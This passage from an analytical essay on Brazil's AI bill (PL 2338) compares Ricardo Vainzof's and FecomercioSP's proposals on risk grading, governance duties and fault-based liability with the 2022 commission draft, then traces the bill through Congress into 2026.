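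He next claimed, without giving figures, that in the great majority of cases harm results from human intervention in developing, deploying or using a system. Even if he was right, people can cause harm without being negligent. Those who included the postcode in the bank's model, for example, may have made that choice carefully. Rosenvald worried about harm from a machine that works exactly as its makers intended. The supplier could then say there was no defect, and the victim might get nothing.

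Vainzof accepted that several parties often contribute to a system, which makes the cause of harm harder to find. He thought it was still possible to identify who controlled the decisions or risks at each stage, from design and development to maintenance and monitoring. The companies involved may well be able to do this from their contracts and records, but an outsider usually can't. Rosenvald proposed using strict liability to make the companies jointly liable to the victim and letting them argue about fault among themselves afterwards.

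Vainzof wrote that opacity affects only some of the more complex deep-learning methods and does not stop anyone from mapping risks. Mulholland focused on what happens after harm occurs. A developer can know in advance that a credit model might discriminate, yet nobody may be able to explain why it refused a particular applicant. She thought that making victims prove fault in such cases was too heavy a burden.

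Deep learning also matters more now than it did in 2022, because generative AI depends on it. Mulholland discusses a São Paulo appeal, decided in October 2024, in which a professional announcer alleged that an advertisement used his voice without permission. The trial judge thought the advertiser's use of a commercial AI tool to make the advertisement was enough to clear the advertiser. The appeal court disagreed and ordered an expert comparison of the voices. Mulholland argues that such a victim has practically no ordinary means of proving that his voice was in the training data.

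Finally, Vainzof predicted that strict liability would discourage investment in AI and that firms would pass the cost on to consumers, with no guarantee of lower risk. Mulholland addressed the same worry on Panel 10. She recalled that people had said in 1990 that the Consumer Defence Code would put an end to new products and services, but industry had kept developing them. Her example shows that strict liability did not stop innovation, but not how much it may have slowed it.

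Vainzof was probably right about prices, but a fault rule leaves the woman to pay the R$5,000 herself, when the bank could have spread it across all its customers. Mulholland, Schreiber and Sampaio all favoured compulsory insurance to spread such losses, although Schreiber warned that the details would take time to work out. Vainzof did not consider insurance in the paper.

Rosenvald also rejected the link between good governance and fault-based liability that is central to Vainzof's proposal. He argued that strict liability creates the incentives for accountability. A bank liable only for negligence has little financial reason to do more than the expected minimum, whereas one that pays for every error saves money by preventing them. He wanted judges to reward exceptionally careful firms within a strict liability system.

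However, Panel 10 speakers Schreiber, Mulholland and Sampaio said that the AI bill should not contain any liability rules, strict or otherwise, because the existing codes were adequate. By August 2023, FecomercioSP had taken much the same position. It described existing liability law as robust, called a special regime for AI reckless, and no longer asked for a general fault rule. By then the commission had proposed strict liability for high-risk systems and presumed fault for the rest, which was worse for most businesses than the existing law. Mulholland, by contrast, had thought in 2022 that it was too early to write liability rules for AI, but in 2026 she criticised PL 2338 for mostly referring judges back to the existing codes, even though it requires them to shift the burden of proof when a system's workings make proof too difficult for the victim.

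## What the final report and the draft did with his arguments

On 1 December 2022, the commission unanimously approved its final report of about 900 pages, which contains the draft substitute, the commission's reasons for it, and summaries of the hearings and written contributions. The commission quoted Vainzof several times and agreed with him on some points. But it also quoted speakers it disagreed with, and where the draft matches his proposal, other people had usually asked for the same thing. The quotations and matches therefore don't show that the commission included any provision because of him.

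### How the report records his views

Vainzof's name appears at least nine times in Senado Federal's summary of the hearings, which groups speakers by subject. He is among thirteen speakers who favoured risk-based regulation, nine who wanted a council with members from several sectors, five who supported self-regulation or co-regulation, and four who supported responsive regulation. The summary lists only him and Paloma Mendes as wanting general governance rules in the law. A footnote that misspells his name as "Vainzoff" covers the guidance his proposed council would give to sector regulators.

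The main text also quotes him on bias in training data, sanctions and innovation. On sanctions, it contrasts his preference for existing penalties with the views of Mendes, Raquel Lima Saraiva and Marcela Mattiuzzo, who all wanted stronger enforcement. Mattiuzzo spoke for Ibrac, an institute for competition and consumer law. On innovation, it quotes his warning against advance interventions that could inhibit AI. This quotation makes him look more hostile to regulation than he was because it appears without the seven duties from his paper.

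Vainzof is not among the ten listed supporters of sector regulation or the five listed speakers who opposed or doubted the need for a new authority, although he had argued for both positions. Counting the names therefore underestimates the support for each. The commission still proposed a central authority, so the numbers did not decide the outcome.

The summary of the hearings does not mention his case for fault-based liability, which he had made almost entirely in the paper. Sergio Paulo Gallindo of Brasscom, an association of technology companies, and Crisleine Yamaji of Febraban, the banking federation, were the other business speakers who came closest to it. Both wanted liability to depend on fault, on the model of the data protection law (LGPD), but Yamaji accepted that the company might have to prove it was not at fault, which Vainzof had not conceded.

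The separate summary of written contributions lists FecomercioSP's paper, along with FIESP's, as supporting a generic definition of AI. It also lists FecomercioSP as one of the few business critics of a law made only of principles. The same passage names ten private-sector contributions that praised the principles-based approach. One came from a group of "business entities" and appears to be the joint paper that FecomercioSP had signed with seventeen other associations. If so, the federation both criticized and praised that approach. In the joint paper, the associations also asked the state to intervene only when absolutely necessary, which is hard to reconcile with seven mandatory duties.

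### His requests and the draft

The draft substitute has 45 articles. The table compares the main ones with what Vainzof or FecomercioSP had asked for.

| Subject | Request | Draft substitute | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk grading | A scale from very low to high | Excessive risk, high risk and everything else | 13–18 |
| High-risk duties | Seven minimum duties | All seven in some form, plus human supervision | 19–26 |
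| Codes of good practice | Sector codes that authorities may recognise and courts may use | Voluntary codes, which can be a sign of good faith and which the authority may approve | 30 |
| Sandboxes | Supervised testing, in the federation's 2021 list | Allowed, but participants remain liable for harm | 38–41 |
| Prohibited uses | None | Three bans, and limits on biometric surveillance | 14–15 |
| Individual rights | None among the seven duties | Information, explanation, challenge, human review and correction of bias | 5–12 |
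| Public impact assessments | Assessments, with no duty to publish | Public conclusions and a public database | 26, 43 |
| Supervising authority | Existing regulators and an advisory council | A central authority that coordinates with sector regulators | 32–34 |
| Sanctions | Existing sector penalties | New penalties, including fines of up to R$50 million per breach | 36 |
| Liability | Fault-based as the general rule | Strict for high and excessive risk, presumed fault for the rest | 27 |

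The draft matches Vainzof's arguments most closely on governance duties. Article 20 requires tests of robustness, accuracy, precision and coverage, which are four of the five qualities in his seventh duty. Article 19 deals with the fifth, security. Article 20 also requires documentation of how a system works and of the decisions behind its construction, deployment and use, which is nearly the same as his third duty.

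The drafters may have worked from his paper, but the similarity has other possible explanations. Both he and the commission of jurists had drawn on the European Commission's proposal. Irina Orssich, an official who worked on that proposal, described its requirements for human oversight, robustness, precision and cybersecurity at the June seminar. Other witnesses had asked for some of the same duties. Diego Machado of the Federal University of Viçosa wanted records covering a system's design, training and use, and Fernanda Viégas of Google wanted developers to document their models and datasets. In its statement of reasons, the commission of jurists does not credit any witness with a provision.

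The draft also applies some duties to the low- and medium-risk systems that he would have left to good market practice. Under Article 19, anyone who supplies or operates an AI system must have internal processes for transparency, security and bias prevention. Article 13 requires the supplier to assess every system's risk level before release. The authority can correct the classification and punish a supplier for a fraudulent or incomplete assessment.

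The draft law lists the high-risk purposes, suppliers apply the list, and the authority can add to it after consulting the sector regulator and the public. Vainzof's paper would have let industry codes decide which systems are high-risk, and Brasscom had wanted companies to classify their own. Under the draft, a code could not exempt an association's members from the high-risk duties.

Codes have a smaller role in the draft than in his scheme. Companies may write them alone or through associations, and the authority must consider a company's adherence when setting a penalty. But the draft has no equivalent of his monitoring bodies or "metaregulators", and no provision directing courts to use codes as a standard of care. The provision on codes probably came from Article 50 of the LGPD, since much of its wording is the same. Gallindo had reminded the commission at the hearings that the LGPD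 already encouraged codes of conduct.

The origin of the sandbox provisions is equally uncertain. Eight speakers had supported sandboxes, and PL 21/2020 already mentioned them.

### Where his examples would fall

Article 17 lists fourteen high-risk purposes. Four of Vainzof's six examples are on the list: credit scoring, robot-assisted surgery, self-driving cars that could injure people, and AI used for safety in critical infrastructure. Face recognition is probably covered too, because the list includes biometric identification systems. But the draft does not define that term, so a bank that compares a customer's face with one stored photograph could argue that it is confirming an identity, not identifying anyone. The customer-service chatbot is not on the list, but it could become high-risk if it decided who received an essential service.

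This treats most of his examples alike. A credit-scoring system and a surgical robot would need the same kinds of documentation, logs, tests and impact assessment, although he had argued that they required different things. Article 20 allows for some differences by tying the required level of reliability to the sector and type of application.

The draft would have covered his real-world cases better than his own list did. COMPAS, the recruitment tool and Foodinho's management of its riders would all have been high-risk. The riders could also have challenged decisions and asked for human review. Budapest Bank's analysis of customers' emotions is not clearly on the draft's high-risk list, but Article 7 would have required the bank to tell customers about it.

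Most of the retail uses FecomercioSP described, such as stock management and delivery routes, would have stayed outside the high-risk category. The shops would still have had duties, because the draft treats a business that uses AI as an operator even if it bought the system from someone else. Article 12 also prohibits systems that may cause direct or indirect discrimination on grounds that include geographical origin and socioeconomic class. A shop whose software charged more in poorer neighbourhoods would need a reasonable and legitimate justification. The authority could set lighter requirements for small firms and startups, but the draft is still more demanding than the voluntary regime Vainzof wanted for low-risk uses.

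### Why the commission went further

The commission wrote that it wanted to combine risk-based regulation with individual rights. Ivar Hartmann of the university Insper and José Renato Laranjeira of LAPIN, a laboratory for internet policy, had recommended this combination at the hearings. Vainzof's proposal included only risk-based regulation. Under the draft, a person refused credit could ask for a free explanation and receive it, normally within fifteen days. The company could extend the deadline once, by another fifteen days, if the case was complex.

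The commission denied that Brazil had to trade rights against innovation. It argued that rights would protect people whom AI already affected every day, while governance rules and clear supervision would give businesses the legal certainty to invest. The second claim is plausible, and Andriei Gutierrez had asked for a law partly to provide that certainty. But businesses would still have to pay to comply, and some of the draft's provisions compromise between the two aims. For example, the conclusions of impact assessments must be public, but companies can withhold trade secrets. Vainzof had also wanted to encourage investment while preserving rights, so he and the commission disagreed more about the means than the goal.

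The commission wanted impact assessments published because companies know much more about their systems than the public does, and it wanted outsiders to be able to examine and debate the risks. The assessments Vainzof argued for could have remained internal documents, like the one at Budapest Bank.

The three bans cover subliminal techniques that lead people to harm themselves, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, and illegitimate or disproportionate social scoring by public authorities. The commission said it banned these uses because they put non-negotiable rights at stake. It did not answer Vainzof's argument that bans harm the economy, but the three bans are so narrow that they would not normally cover any of his six examples.

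His paper left open what should happen when no safeguard can reduce a risk enough. Article 21 of the draft requires public bodies to stop using a system in that case. The draft has no equivalent automatic rule for companies, though the authority could suspend a company's system as a penalty or take preventive measures if it feared irreparable harm.

The draft let the executive choose the central authority, which could be an existing body such as the data protection authority (ANPD). It therefore did not require the new agency that Vainzof opposed, but the authority would have much more power than the advisory council he favored. It would write rules, inspect companies and impose penalties. It would also run a permanent forum with sector regulators. Business, academia and civil society would have no guaranteed seats in the forum, but they could take part in the public consultations required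 before new rules.

The new penalties would also apply in sectors whose existing rules had none. They ranged from a warning to a permanent ban on a system, and fines on private companies could not exceed 2% of the group's turnover in Brazil. The commission did include some elements of responsive regulation. The authority would apply sanctions gradually and give credit for cooperation and prompt correction, and it could settle cases by agreement. It would also have to take into account other administrative penalties for the same act, which partly meets FecomercioSP's later objection about double punishment.

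On liability, the commission accepted Vainzof's premise that the rule should depend on the level of risk, but rejected his conclusion. Gustavo Camargo of P&D Brasil, another association of technology companies, had also proposed tying liability to risk at the hearings, citing a 2020 European Parliament resolution that kept fault-based liability for low-risk AI. The commission adopted this approach despite the doubts of the liability specialists. Caitlin Mulholland thought such a classification premature for Brazil, and Gisela Sampaio liked the idea but doubted that the country was ready.

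The woman with the wrong credit score would benefit from strict liability, because credit scoring is high-risk. To avoid paying, the bank would have to prove, for example, that she or a third party was solely responsible for the loss. If a low-risk system had caused the harm, the bank could try to rebut the presumption of fault, and having followed a code might help.

Under one part of Article 27, each supplier or operator of a high-risk system would pay only according to its share in causing the harm, which is closer to Vainzof's position than to Nelson Rosenvald's call for joint liability. Article 29 kept the Consumer Defence Code in force for consumer cases, a question Vainzof's paper had left open. In its reasons, the commission presented strict liability as a consequence of grading rules by risk and did not address his warning that strict liability would discourage investment.

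### The bill in Congress

Pacheco introduced the draft as PL 2338 in 2023, and the Senate passed an amended version on 10 December 2024. The amended version was somewhat closer than the draft to Vainzof's position on the regulator, with a coordinating authority working alongside sector regulators in a national system. It also largely replaced the draft's liability rules with existing law, as FecomercioSP had asked in 2023. But the liability specialists had asked for the same thing a year earlier, so the change is not good evidence of the federation's influence.

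Whether the Senate kept the responsive approach is less clear. In *Atuação parlamentar e a Teoria da Regulação Responsiva na Regulação da IA*, Dalmoro (2025), who works for the Senate, compared Pacheco's original bill with three later Senate versions. He used software to find terms associated with responsive regulation and the connections between them, and concluded that the senators' changes had moved the bill away from the theory. This evidence is indirect, because a law can provide for gradual sanctions without using the theory's vocabulary. His conclusion also does not settle how much room the bill leaves for industry codes.

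The Chamber of Deputies could still change all of this. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote in June 2026 to seek an agreement with the Senate. The Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would take place after that year's elections. The bill was still before the Chamber on 1 October, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). If the deputies amend the bill, it will have to go back to the Senate, which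 is probably why Motta wanted an agreement first.
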